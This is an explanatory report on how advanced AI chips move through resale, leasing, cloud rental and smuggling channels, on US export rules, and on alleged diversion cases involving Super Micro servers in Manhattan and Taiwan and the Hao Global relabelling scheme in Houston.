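# Secondary and Grey Markets for AI Chips and the Limits of Compute Oversight

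## How AI chips are sold and what regulators try to track

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best known, including the H100, H200, B200 and B300, are designed by Nvidia, a Californian company. Buyers usually get them inside servers that hold eight or more. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. A seller needs an export licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the rules. An export licence is permission to send a controlled item to a given country or customer.

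Most of these controls apply at the first sale. But a chip works for years, and its owner can resell it, lease it, smuggle it over a border or rent it out by the hour. The secondary market is any sale, lease or rental, legal or not, after the first sale to a customer. Part of it is a grey market, which means trade outside the maker's authorised channels, including trade that breaks US export rules but is lawful where the buyer is. Diversion means sending a chip to a user or country other than the one the buyer declared or BIS permitted.

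### Why regulators watch chips

AI chips are easier to track than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy software and data at almost no cost, and researchers carry what they know in their heads. A chip is a physical object with a serial number, and few companies can design or manufacture one. In July 2024 Semafor put the price of an eight-chip Nvidia server on China's underground market at around $300,000, or about $37,500 a chip, so buying thousands of them means moving a great deal of money.

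Sales are also concentrated. Four direct customers accounted for 65% of what customers owed Nvidia in late October 2025, according to Game Industry Library (2025), a summary of the company's accounts. But Nvidia's direct customers include firms that build servers and resell them, so knowing who the direct customers are does not show who ends up with the chips.

The US government's stated concern is mainly military. BIS argues in its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that China uses such chips to speed up military decisions and to improve the design and testing of weapons, including nuclear weapons. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) give a longer-term reason to check compliance with the controls, which is that the same checks could one day monitor an international agreement on advanced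 AI.

Both aims depend on oversight of computing power, or "compute oversight", which assumes that a government or seller knows who holds large numbers of chips. Small holdings matter less, and BIS tells exporters to look harder at data centres of 10 megawatts or more. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so a 10-megawatt site can power roughly 1,000 servers, or 8,000 chips, and somewhat fewer once cooling is included. The assumption can fail even if no chips go missing, because a regulator may know which building houses 8,000 chips but not whose models run on them.

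### One chip's path, and the records it leaves

An H100 may pass through several companies before it reaches a data centre in, say, Southeast Asia. Nvidia sells the chip to a server maker, such as Super Micro or Dell, which builds it into a server with seven other H100s. The server maker may sell the server directly to the data centre or to a distributor, a wholesaler that rarely sells to end customers and works through resellers instead. There are few large distributors, and Avellar and Grunewald single out Arrow Electronics, Ingram Micro and TD Synnex. Resellers are numerous, small and spread around the world. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia.

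Nvidia invoices the server maker, the server maker invoices the distributor, and so on down the chain. Each seller knows its own buyer, but no party routinely holds all the invoices.

The US government can track chips best when they cross the US border. Before a shipment leaves, the exporter or its freight forwarder files the details electronically. BIS, the Census Bureau and customs officers can consult the filing, but the public cannot. If the sale needs a licence, BIS also has an application that lists quantities and names an end user. The carrier has a waybill and tracking data, and the receiving warehouse has a log of what arrived. An auditor can compare these records to check whether the goods moved as the exporter declared. However, a server that a factory in Taiwan ships directly to a third country never passes through a US port and may have no US export filing.

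BIS has much less information about chips after they are delivered. Its files show cumulative shipments, but not how many of those chips are still installed. Its general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, although data centres that BIS has approved in advance, called validated end users, must keep them and report twice a year. If the data centre in this example later sells forty servers to a broker, the evidence may consist of a contract and a bank transfer, both in a country where BIS needs the local government's help to see them.

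Avellar and Grunewald conclude that tracing every chip's paper trail is not feasible. They would have auditors trace a random sample, and only to confirm that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not themselves selling to prohibited customers. They think even this would catch only actors of low to moderate sophistication, because people can forge documents and hide behind obscure corporate structures. Frank Kung, an analyst at the market research firm TrendForce, similarly said in *Underground Network* (2024), an account of how Nvidia chips reach China, that it is "very difficult to track" whether a sale runs through a distributor or another intermediary.

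Sales figures by country do not show whether chips are being diverted. *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*, in The Economist, reports that China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from about 22% before the first controls to 13%, while sales to Singapore, a city with few end users, more than doubled to nearly 18% of the total. These figures could reflect large-scale diversion, or multinational companies paying through Singapore offices for servers they run elsewhere.

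### Four channels

After the first sale, chips or access to them pass to others in four main ways, and each leaves a different gap in the records.

Much of the resale trade is ordinary business in used or surplus equipment. A resale can still need a US licence, even if the server stays in the same country, because BIS treats a change of end user or end use as a "transfer (in-country)" and regulates it along with exports. After a resale, the first seller's records still show the original buyer as the owner.

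A finance company or data-centre operator that leases out servers keeps title to them while another firm uses them for months or years. An accurate ownership record may therefore be of little help in identifying who is using the machines.

Smuggling physically moves chips to a country or customer that the seller has no licence to supply. The Economist describes goods that pass through several jurisdictions and front companies on the way to China, with doctored export papers and false labels to get them past customs. Such shipments often leave many records, but these are false. Many schemes need a pass-through company, which buys chips in its own name to hand on to a hidden buyer.

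A cloud provider rents out computing capacity over the internet, and a cloud reseller rents capacity from a provider and rents it on to its own customers, without any chips being moved. The provider may not know who those customers are. For most of the period since 2022, US rules covered this channel least, because they dealt with the shipment and transfer of goods. BIS's position in May 2025 was that supplying chips to a cloud company could need a licence if the seller knew that the company would train models for Chinese parties and that those models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. This did not include ordinary commercial rental.

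A company can easily combine these channels, for example by buying servers lawfully in one country, leasing them to an affiliate in another and letting the affiliate sell computing time on them to anyone.

### Two units of measurement

US rules sort chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. The H200 has the same processor with more and faster memory, so its TPP is also the same. A B200 performs about 2,250 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 36,000.

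To add up shipments of different chips, analysts use H100-equivalents, which express each chip's computing power as a number of H100s. A simple conversion divides the chip's TPP by the H100's. A B200 then counts as 36,000 ÷ 15,800, or about 2.3 H100-equivalents, and a server with eight B200s counts as about 18. The research group Epoch AI counts alleged diversions to China in this unit. A conversion based on TPP leaves out memory, so an H200 counts as exactly one H100 although it runs many models faster.

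### The US rules in order

BIS issued the first controls, aimed at China, on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced AI chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking equipment. They applied to chips that both scored 4,800 or more on what is now the TPP scale and exchanged data with other chips above a set speed. Nvidia responded with versions for Chinese customers that exchanged data more slowly but were otherwise much the same.

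A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced that test with a simpler one, under which slower links no longer exempted a powerful chip. The rule took effect on 17 November 2023 and extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries, partly to stop chips reaching China through them. BIS would presume approval of licence applications for most of these countries, but denial for Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo ("Country Group D:5"), which include China.

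Under the "headquarters rule", which the same regulation introduced, a seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the company operates elsewhere. For example, a seller needs a licence to supply a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia.

Nvidia then sold China the H20, a chip with a TPP of only about 2,400 but with fast memory. On 9 April 2025 the US government told the company that the H20 would also need a licence, according to a securities filing (Nvidia, 2025). The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or the speed of its links, so a low TPP was no longer enough to keep a chip free of controls. In practice, the licence requirement worked as a ban. Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20 stock and purchase commitments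 in its results for the quarter. The government later granted some licences, but sales under them had brought in only about $50 million by the company's November 2025 accounts.

Policy then turned towards selling China something better. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, the agency considers exports to China case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 passes both tests and the B200 fails them. The conditions are heavy:

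- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent US laboratory must test a sample from every shipment before it leaves.
- The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the applicant must list remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

The relaxation covers only direct exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still applies a presumption of denial to re-exports from third countries and to sales to Chinese companies' operations abroad.

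Few chips have reached China under this policy. On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies, had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). In November Nvidia stopped shipping US-approved chips to China. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that its chief executive did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

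Meanwhile, an accident of drafting had made it unclear whether the headquarters rule still applied. In January 2025 BIS had published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, and had moved the headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips into it. In May 2025 the agency announced that it would not enforce the scheme's new requirements, and exporters began to ask whether the older requirement had gone too. On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the November 2023 requirement had applied all along. Genuine data-centre operators could keep using the chips they already had until further notice. The guidance covered supplying chips to Chinese-owned companies, but not renting from a data centre that somebody else owned, which BIS took up in a rule of November 2026.

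### Who is liable after a resale

US export law still applies to a chip after it changes hands. Avellar and Grunewald quote US government guidance on this point: "The law follows the goods". A broker in Kuala Lumpur who sends a controlled server to China without a licence therefore violates US rules even if he has never been to the United States. BIS can impose civil penalties on him by its own decision, but to arrest him, the Justice Department has to indict him and obtain his extradition.

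Sellers earlier in the chain face much less legal risk. Nvidia or a server maker is liable for what a distributor or reseller does with the goods only if it had "knowledge" that diversion would occur. BIS defines knowledge broadly to include both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability", which the authorities may infer from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of them.

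BIS's *"Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags* explains what this requires of a company in practice. A know-your-customer check is a seller's inquiry into who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the goods. A red flag is any abnormal circumstance that suggests a wrong destination or use. If there are no red flags, the seller may take the customer's word and has no duty to verify it. If there is one, the seller must inquire, and if the answers do not resolve it, the seller must either drop the deal or submit the facts to BIS. A company may not "self-blind", for instance by telling its sales staff to keep customers from mentioning where the goods are going. An employee's knowledge can be attributed to the whole firm.

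BIS's May 2025 guidance adds warning signs specific to AI chips, including a customer that never bought such chips before October 2022, a bulk order to a residential address, and a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power and cooling to run the servers. It also suggests asking buyers whether they will use, stock, rent out or resell the goods, and to whom they would resell them. Asking these questions is only advised, and a competent pass-through company will have answers ready. The standard works best against sellers who ignore obvious warning signs and does little when a buyer has deceived the seller well.

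The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, describes the duty more strictly, as a requirement to trace end users down the supply chain. It also finds that enforcement gaps remain. BIS's own guidance is less strict and lets a seller who sees no red flags rely on the customer's declaration without checking further.

Many governments outside the United States have no obligation to enforce American controls. *Underground Network* describes a student who carried Nvidia chips out of Singapore. Trade lawyers said he had broken no Singaporean law, since Singapore did not restrict the export of those chips.

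Receiving and selling restricted Nvidia chips is legal in China despite the US ban, as the Financial Times reported in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. But China has its own import rules. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Beijing was admitting H200s only with individual approval, and that most of each company's US-licensed allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland.

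## Super Micro servers and the Southeast Asian buyer

The largest US prosecution over diverted AI chips concerns servers that Super Micro, a Californian manufacturer, sold to a company in Southeast Asia. On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed charges accusing three men of conspiring to send those servers on to China without a licence. One of the men has pleaded guilty, another denies the charges and the third is at large. No jury has heard the evidence, so the prosecutors' account remains an allegation except for what the guilty plea covers.

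### Three defendants and a buyer called Company-1

Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a US citizen who was 71 when charged, co-founded Super Micro in 1993. He sat on its board and was senior vice president for business development, and Fortune (2026) described him as close to the chief executive, Charles Liang. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, 53, was a general manager in the company's Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, 44, was an outside contractor and broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Chang and Sun are citizens of Taiwan.

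The buyer was a pass-through company that prosecutors identify only as "Company-1". The Justice Department's announcement of the case, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, describes how the trade allegedly worked. Liaw and Chang dealt with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives at Company-1 what to order, and Company-1 sent purchase orders to Super Micro in its own name. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A logistics firm then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.

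Up to the delivery to Company-1, this would have looked like an ordinary export sale. Super Micro sold the servers and Company-1 received them, but the claim that Company-1 would use them itself was false. Super Micro had to approve each allocation of servers internally, and prosecutors allege that the defendants and Company-1's executives forged documents to get that approval.

China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) dates the start of the conspiracy to around October 2023, the month BIS issued its broader chip rule. The purchases followed in 2024 and 2025 and included servers with H100, H200 and B200 chips, which Super Micro had no licence to send to China.

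### How much reached China

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, a figure that news reports often give as the amount smuggled. For example, Singh, Freifeld and Nellis wrote for Reuters on the day of the announcement that the three men were charged with helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion of technology to China.

The Justice Department makes a narrower claim. It values Company-1's purchases over two years at $2.5 billion, but it quantifies diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when it alleges that at least $510 million worth of US-assembled servers went to China. That is about a fifth of the two-year total. For the rest of the period, prosecutors refer to "massive quantities" without giving a number.

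If the allegations are right, the amount diverted therefore lies between $510 million and $2.5 billion. The replica servers that inspectors later found in Company-1's warehouses do not narrow the range much. They numbered in the thousands, but $510 million buys about 1,700 servers at the roughly $300,000 each that Semafor reported in 2024, so many of the replicas could have stood in for machines that left that spring.

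### The checks at Super Micro

As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team became suspicious, put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly tried to get the holds lifted. Prosecutors also accuse Chang of arranging a "friendly" auditor and of agreeing with Company-1's executives on how to manage the auditors' access.

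The team had good reason to ask whether Company-1 had anywhere to run so many machines. Chang allegedly helped to supply false leases that made it appear Company-1 had rented enough data-centre space. Leases are easy to forge, and the team could have verified these only by checking with the landlord or the power company.

In August 2025 the team counted 2,107 servers in Company-1's stock, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. At eight chips each, that would be nearly 17,000 chips. Prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China and that the defendants had filled the storage sites with non-working copies, which the team may have counted accurately.

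One auditor was "off-site enjoying entertainment" at Company-1's expense instead of carrying out the audit, as the California broadcaster KEYT reported from the indictment, and Sun supplied photos and videos of the staged machines.

Storing the servers made the deception easier. A running server uses power, gives off heat and answers commands, unlike a replica, but an auditor who finds servers switched off in a warehouse can judge them only by their casing and labels. Running 2,107 eight-chip H100 servers would take roughly 21 megawatts, and Company-1 would have struggled to fake a site of that size. The storage was also a reason for doubt, because chips lose value as newer ones appear and a genuine operator would want to install them quickly.

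### The Commerce Department's visit

In December 2025 the Commerce Department carried out an end-use check, a post-sale inspection to see whether goods are where the buyer said they would be and are being used as declared. The government inspectors had no sales relationship with Company-1 and faced no pressure from colleagues at Super Micro, but Company-1 still controlled the warehouse and knew they were coming.

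Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations for the inspection. The Justice Department alleges that Sun and another broker took replicas already used in the August audit, moved labels and serial-number stickers onto them and packed them in Super Micro's boxes. EconoTimes dates the recording to 18 December, the day before the inspection. Prosecutors also allege that Sun answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

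Checking serial numbers is stricter than counting machines because each number ties one machine to one sale. A replica with no number, or an invented one, would fail the check. But the check works only if the number stays with its machine, and a sticker can be moved. The false identity got round a different safeguard, the on-site interview. Inspectors can compare people's answers with the paperwork, but this is of little use if the person answering helped to stage the scene.

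The Justice Department calls the December staging "an attempt to pass" the inspection. It does not say in its announcement whether the inspectors believed what they saw or already had doubts. Prosecutors filed the indictment three months later.

### Pleas and court dates

All three men face charges of conspiring to violate the export-control statute, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and of conspiring to smuggle goods and conspiring to defraud the United States, which carry up to five years each.

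Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to the court docket cited in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026). He admitted those three conspiracies and a fourth count concerning obstruction of justice. EconoTimes dates his written plea agreement to 12 November and reports that he must provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. He is under home detention in New York, and the court has set his sentencing for 8 September 2027.

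Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. His trial was first set for November 2026. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, attributed an initial postponement to March 2027 to a disclosure by Liaw's lawyer that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not mean the company is a suspect. Sun is due to be sentenced four months after Liaw's court date, so the judge could take any testimony against Liaw into account.

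Chang lives in Taiwan, according to prosecutors, and remains at large. The United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan, so he may never stand trial in Manhattan.

### What the companies said about the US case

Prosecutors have charged neither Super Micro nor Nvidia. Super Micro stressed this in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), published on the day of the arrests. Converge Digest reported that the company put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun. Super Micro described the alleged conduct as a breach of its policies. Liaw left the board within a day, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026).

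A week later Liang wrote to stakeholders that the company had itself been a victim of deception. Super Micro appointed an acting chief compliance officer. Its independent directors, with help from an outside law firm and a consultancy, began investigating the alleged conduct and the wider export-compliance programme.

Prosecutors allege that the defendants deceived Super Micro's compliance team, which partly supports Liang. But Liaw was a director and one of the company's most senior executives. BIS could attribute anything he knew to the company, so Super Micro could still face a civil penalty even if its compliance team was unaware.

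Nvidia was further removed from the sale. It supplied chips to Super Micro, and prosecutors have not described any contract between Nvidia and Company-1. Nvidia's position, as Patel summarises it, is that it follows the export rules and cannot see what happens to hardware after it leaves authorised channels. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly criticised Super Micro's compliance programme and urged the company to improve it, according to the Taiwanese news report *輝達高階經理與美超微員工涉走私AI伺服器至中國 台灣檢方起訴九人* (何, 2026). By the time the report appeared in August, Taiwanese prosecutors had indicted one of Nvidia's managers.

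### The Keelung indictment

The Taiwanese case is a separate investigation into different servers. On 20 May 2026 Taiwan's coast guard photographed high-end Super Micro servers in a warehouse in the northern port of Keelung, as shown in Taipei Times' *Tech execs held in China chip smuggling case*. Prosecutors searched the homes and offices of six suspects soon afterwards. AsiaOne's *Taiwan detains Nvidia employee in Super Micro probe, Taiwan media says* (2026) reports that on 24 July they searched an Nvidia employee's home and workplace, then detained the employee. Prosecutors announced the indictment on 24 August.

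Some reports count eight accused and others nine. According to Taipei Times (2026), prosecutors charged eight people with breach of trust and forgery over the servers, and a ninth in a related case about money allegedly siphoned from a distributor. Reports also differ on who employed the accused. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), from Taiwan's Central News Agency, takes its list of employers from the prosecutors' statement, which identifies the accused only by surname.

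| Accused | Employer and post | The firm's place in the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Chang (not Steven Chang) | Nvidia's Taiwan office, distribution manager | Chip designer |
| Lin | Super Micro's Taiwan branch, sales manager | Server maker |
| Wang | Super Micro's Taiwan branch, sales manager | Server maker |
| Lu | Albatron Technology, chief executive | Distributor for Super Micro |
| Chen | Flying Tiger Technology, president | Declared buyer |
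| Tsai | Chief Telecom, project manager | Data centre where the servers were supposed to go |
| Yu | Chance See International, head | Customs clearance |
| Wang | Long Wins, head | Trading company |
| Ho (related case only) | Quintai Electronics, head | Alleged issuer of false invoices to Albatron |

One of the nine worked for Nvidia and two worked for Super Micro. Lin and Lu face charges in both cases. Prosecutors say another man surnamed Chen actually controlled Flying Tiger. He is wanted but has not been indicted.

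These servers contained Nvidia's B300, a newer chip than any in the Manhattan case, and the rules for buying them were strict on paper. A buyer had to be on an Nvidia whitelist, document who would use the servers and for what, and agree not to resell them. For orders of more than eight servers, staff from both Nvidia and Super Micro had to inspect the site.

Prosecutors allege that Flying Tiger got onto the whitelist in early 2025, though they have not disclosed how, and that the two Chens planned the exports in July. Flying Tiger ordered 130 servers, supposedly for a facility at Chief Telecom. The defendants allegedly knew that the facility lacked the electricity and bandwidth for them. At 10 kilowatts each, 130 H100 servers would need 1.3 megawatts, and B300 servers draw more. This is still well below BIS's 10-megawatt threshold for closer scrutiny.

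The site visit took place, but according to The Next Web (2026), prosecutors say Nvidia's Chang and one of the Super Micro managers took "unsuspecting" colleagues to the data centre and concealed that Flying Tiger had never leased enough space there. Chang then reported the verification as complete and asked Nvidia to approve the order, and Super Micro agreed to the sale.

The deal was split into three batches of two, 64 and 64 servers. After the first two servers arrived, the original buyer could not pay, and Albatron's Lu allegedly found a Chinese buyer. The head of Long Wins helped bring in another for the next 64. During this stage, Super Micro's Wang hinted to his colleague Lin that he knew where the servers were going. Lin agreed to give him a share of the money to keep the matter quiet, according to the prosecutors' account in *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language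 Central News Agency report.

Altogether 74 servers reached China, which is 592 chips at eight to a server. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026), an Associated Press report, breaks down the alleged routes:

- 50 went through Indonesia.
- 16 went directly to China.
- Eight went to Japan, then Hong Kong, then mainland China.

Taiwanese customs officers stopped the other 56 servers, which were bound for a company in Japan, after noticing irregularities in the paperwork. Prosecutors put the gain from the completed sales at more than $21.2 million, or about $287,000 a server, and say it went to the Chen who is still at large.

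Unlike the American charges, breach of trust is an offence against an employer or client, so in the server case Taiwanese prosecutors treat Nvidia and Super Micro largely as victims. They have asked for the maximum sentence of five years for four defendants, including Nvidia's Chang, whom they call the "key figure" in the release of the servers and accuse of hiding that the payments came from a Chinese company. They have asked for leniency for Ho and Lu, who confessed to taking Albatron's money and cooperated.

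Super Micro said its cooperation with the Taiwanese authorities led to the arrests of its two former employees. Nvidia said publicly in August that it would work with the authorities to help them resolve the allegations. It seems to have gone further in private. Constantin (2026) reported in November, in *Nvidia pressed Taiwan over indicted manager*, that Nvidia had told Taiwanese officials it disagreed with the charges against its employee, and had asked the chip manufacturer TSMC for advice, which TSMC declined to give. Keelung prosecutors said they knew nothing of any such approach, according to 三立新聞網's *高階AI晶片外流中國！台籍資深經理被收押 輝達被爆曾求助台灣官員* (2026).

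On 4 December 2026, Nvidia postponed its quarterly report because of an independent inquiry relating to Huang, according to 정 (2026), in *엔비디아 대만 법인 직원 등 AI칩 中 밀수출로 기소돼*, a Korean report based on the Japanese agency Kyodo. Nvidia said it was reviewing whether product shipments from Taiwan had broken US export rules. Kyodo suggested that the Keelung case might be connected, but Nvidia has not confirmed this.

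### Insiders and box counts

A company's export checks mostly assume that the customer may be dishonest but the company's staff are honest. Sales staff, who benefit from the sale, collect the buyer's documents, arrange the site visit and describe the customer to the compliance team. If the allegations are true, the people in this role in both cases were working with the buyer, and the compliance teams were judging evidence that their colleagues had prepared.

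Nvidia and Super Micro's inspection in Taiwan failed because the alleged scheme had a member in each firm. Requiring two companies to inspect should otherwise help, because a dishonest salesperson at one would have to fool the other. The honest colleagues on the visit saw a real data centre with real equipment. To spot the problem, they would have needed to get Flying Tiger's lease or the site's power capacity from someone other than the people showing them round.

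The count of 2,107 had a different weakness, which was that it could expose a buyer who had sold the servers and left the warehouse empty, but not one willing to pay for thousands of replicas. The replicas would be expensive, but they would cost little compared with $510 million of servers, so a physical count probably deters a broker with forty machines better than a scheme of this size. An inspector who switched on a random sample would have caught the replicas at once.

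These cases cannot show how often inspections fail, because prosecutors have no reason to describe an audit that led a seller to turn a buyer away, and such refusals seldom become public. The Taiwan case differs from the other in that customs officials stopped the last 56 servers at the border. Those officials had no part in the sale and did not depend on the seller's staff for information about the buyer.

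## Small brokers, front companies and relabelled boxes

Most of the other American prosecutions involve smaller quantities than the Super Micro servers, from a few dozen chips to several thousand. Many of the defendants ran small businesses, and some used a front company, a pass-through whose stated business is invented or dormant. The fullest record comes from Operation Gatekeeper, a Houston-centred investigation, because one broker pleaded guilty and an undercover agent saw part of the scheme.

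### Hao Global's orders from Lenovo

Alan Hao Hsu, a naturalised US citizen living near Houston, and his company Hao Global LLC pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, he and others knowingly exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*, citing court documents, puts the total at more than 7,000 chips.

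Hsu founded Hao Global in 2014 and left it idle for ten years. When it started buying chips in October 2024, it operated from a vacant office suite with a fake address, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*, a local news report. The US attorney in Houston described it as a shell with "virtually no assets or resources", in remarks carried by the Texas public broadcaster KEDT (2025). The money came from more than $50 million in wire transfers that investigators traced to China.

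The Wire China, a news magazine, identified the seller as Lenovo, the computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina, and reconstructed the orders from court papers. In October 2024 Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards for $10.8 million. A baseboard is a circuit board that connects up to eight chips and fits into a server, so this was about 480 chips at $22,500 each. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team that the chips were for a user in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. Lenovo needed no licence from BIS because a sale from one US company to another is not an export. In November a courier collected the boards from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina, took them to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

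A Hong Kong logistics company called Fortune Global was behind the second order. It wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on 300 baseboards, which held 2,400 chips and cost $55.6 million. This time he named an AI company in Thailand, another country to which exports needed no licence, as the user. Hsu and Lenovo agreed to split the order into three transactions. The first 32 baseboards reached Atlanta in February, where BIS agents detained them because the shipping information was wrong.

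The $160 million total includes chips that Hsu ordered but never received. He paid $53 million, according to Covering Katy, while BIS agents put his purchases at $60 million or more. The government seized part of what he bought. The chips that reached China through Hao Global were therefore probably worth tens of millions of dollars.

### How Nvidia boards became "adapters"

On 14 March, about a month after the detention in Atlanta, Hao Global arranged to collect more chips from the same supplier, according to *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a BIS agent's sworn statement against one of Hsu's alleged associates. Either BIS had warned Lenovo by then and the sale went ahead anyway, or it had not, and Lenovo's staff may have had no new reason to ask questions.

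The next day the chips arrived at a logistics firm's warehouse in New York, at the request of a Chinese logistics company. The Chinese company's orders to the warehouse listed the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets, but not their contents.

Men described as "engineers" then came to "test and inspect" the goods. *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), a statement by a second BIS agent, alleges that Fanyue Gong, the owner of a small technology company in Brooklyn, hired them to hide where the goods came from. One of the men told agents that he had done the work four or five times. Gong paid him in cash or by cheque, let him use his vehicle and sent him warehouse addresses through an encrypted group chat with 20 to 30 members. The labels were already at each warehouse when he arrived. Gong never told him what they were for, but the man had seen videos about the export ban and suspected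 that "it was not a good thing".

The engineers covered Nvidia's product codes with the new labels, which carried the brand name SANDKYAN. Fox believes the smugglers invented the name, since agents searching public sources found no such company. Stickers on the outside of the boxes described the contents as an "Adapter Group" made in Taiwan and gave new product numbers, serial numbers and QR codes. Someone had also taped over the anti-tampering seals. The relabelling was meant to separate genuine chips from the numbers that tied them to a sale, whereas in the Super Micro case the defendants allegedly moved genuine serial numbers onto replicas to satisfy an inspector.

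Trucks took the repacked goods to a New York shipping company. From 12 March 2025 the company filed export declarations for adapter groups, modules and boards, marked them "no license required" and left the export classification blank. The declared destination was an air-freight facility near Toronto's airport. One bill of lading listed the Hong Kong logistics company as the recipient of 23 "Sandkyan" adapters. Because the goods were described as adapters, the smugglers had little need to hide a Hong Kong address. The Canadian filings named a Colorado company as the exporter. Its address was a co-working space where nobody had heard of it.

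These declarations had been in the government's database for up to two months when agents searched for them in May. Fox regards leaving the classification field blank as a known method of concealment, but the agents looked up this shipping company only after someone told them about the warehouse.

### The tip and the ransom

On 10 May 2025, agents received information about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse that the logistics firm had also leased. Fourteen pallets were already there and 26 more were on the way. Two days later, an undercover agent entered the warehouse and watched two engineers changing labels. One told him in Mandarin that the new labels were for "export purposes" and that they should probably not discuss it further.

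Agents removed more than $30 million worth of chips and other equipment, but Hao Global had not supplied all of it. Two bills of lading named a retailer in Massachusetts as the seller, and an invoice showed an Australian company buying 100 H200s. The warehouse was apparently a collection point for several suppliers, so arresting one broker would not have stopped the others from using it.

The smugglers thought the undercover agent had stolen the goods. A man linked to the Hong Kong logistics company offered him $1 million to return them if a team could inspect them first. Prosecutors allege that Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing data-centre company, helped organise the inspectors and agreed to make sure they did not mention China. On 27 May, in view of surveillance cameras, the team opened SANDKYAN boxes and compared the contents with photographs of Nvidia labels.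 An associate then wired the $1 million to a government-controlled account. The next day the smugglers came back with three lorries, and agents detained the goods, according to The Wire China.

Fox also alleges that Yuan helped invent a story to persuade BIS to release the equipment. Yuan's company stored a separate batch of chips that later left the country. An employee said Yuan had told them not to put false labels on that batch because he thought the labels would look suspicious.

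In all, the government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, nearly a third of the $160 million in Hsu's plea, though the two figures cover partly different goods.

### Hsu's plea and the postponed trial

The US attorney called Hsu's conviction the first in an AI diversion case. KEDT dates the conviction to November 2025, a month after the Department of Justice dates the pleas. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, and the court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026.

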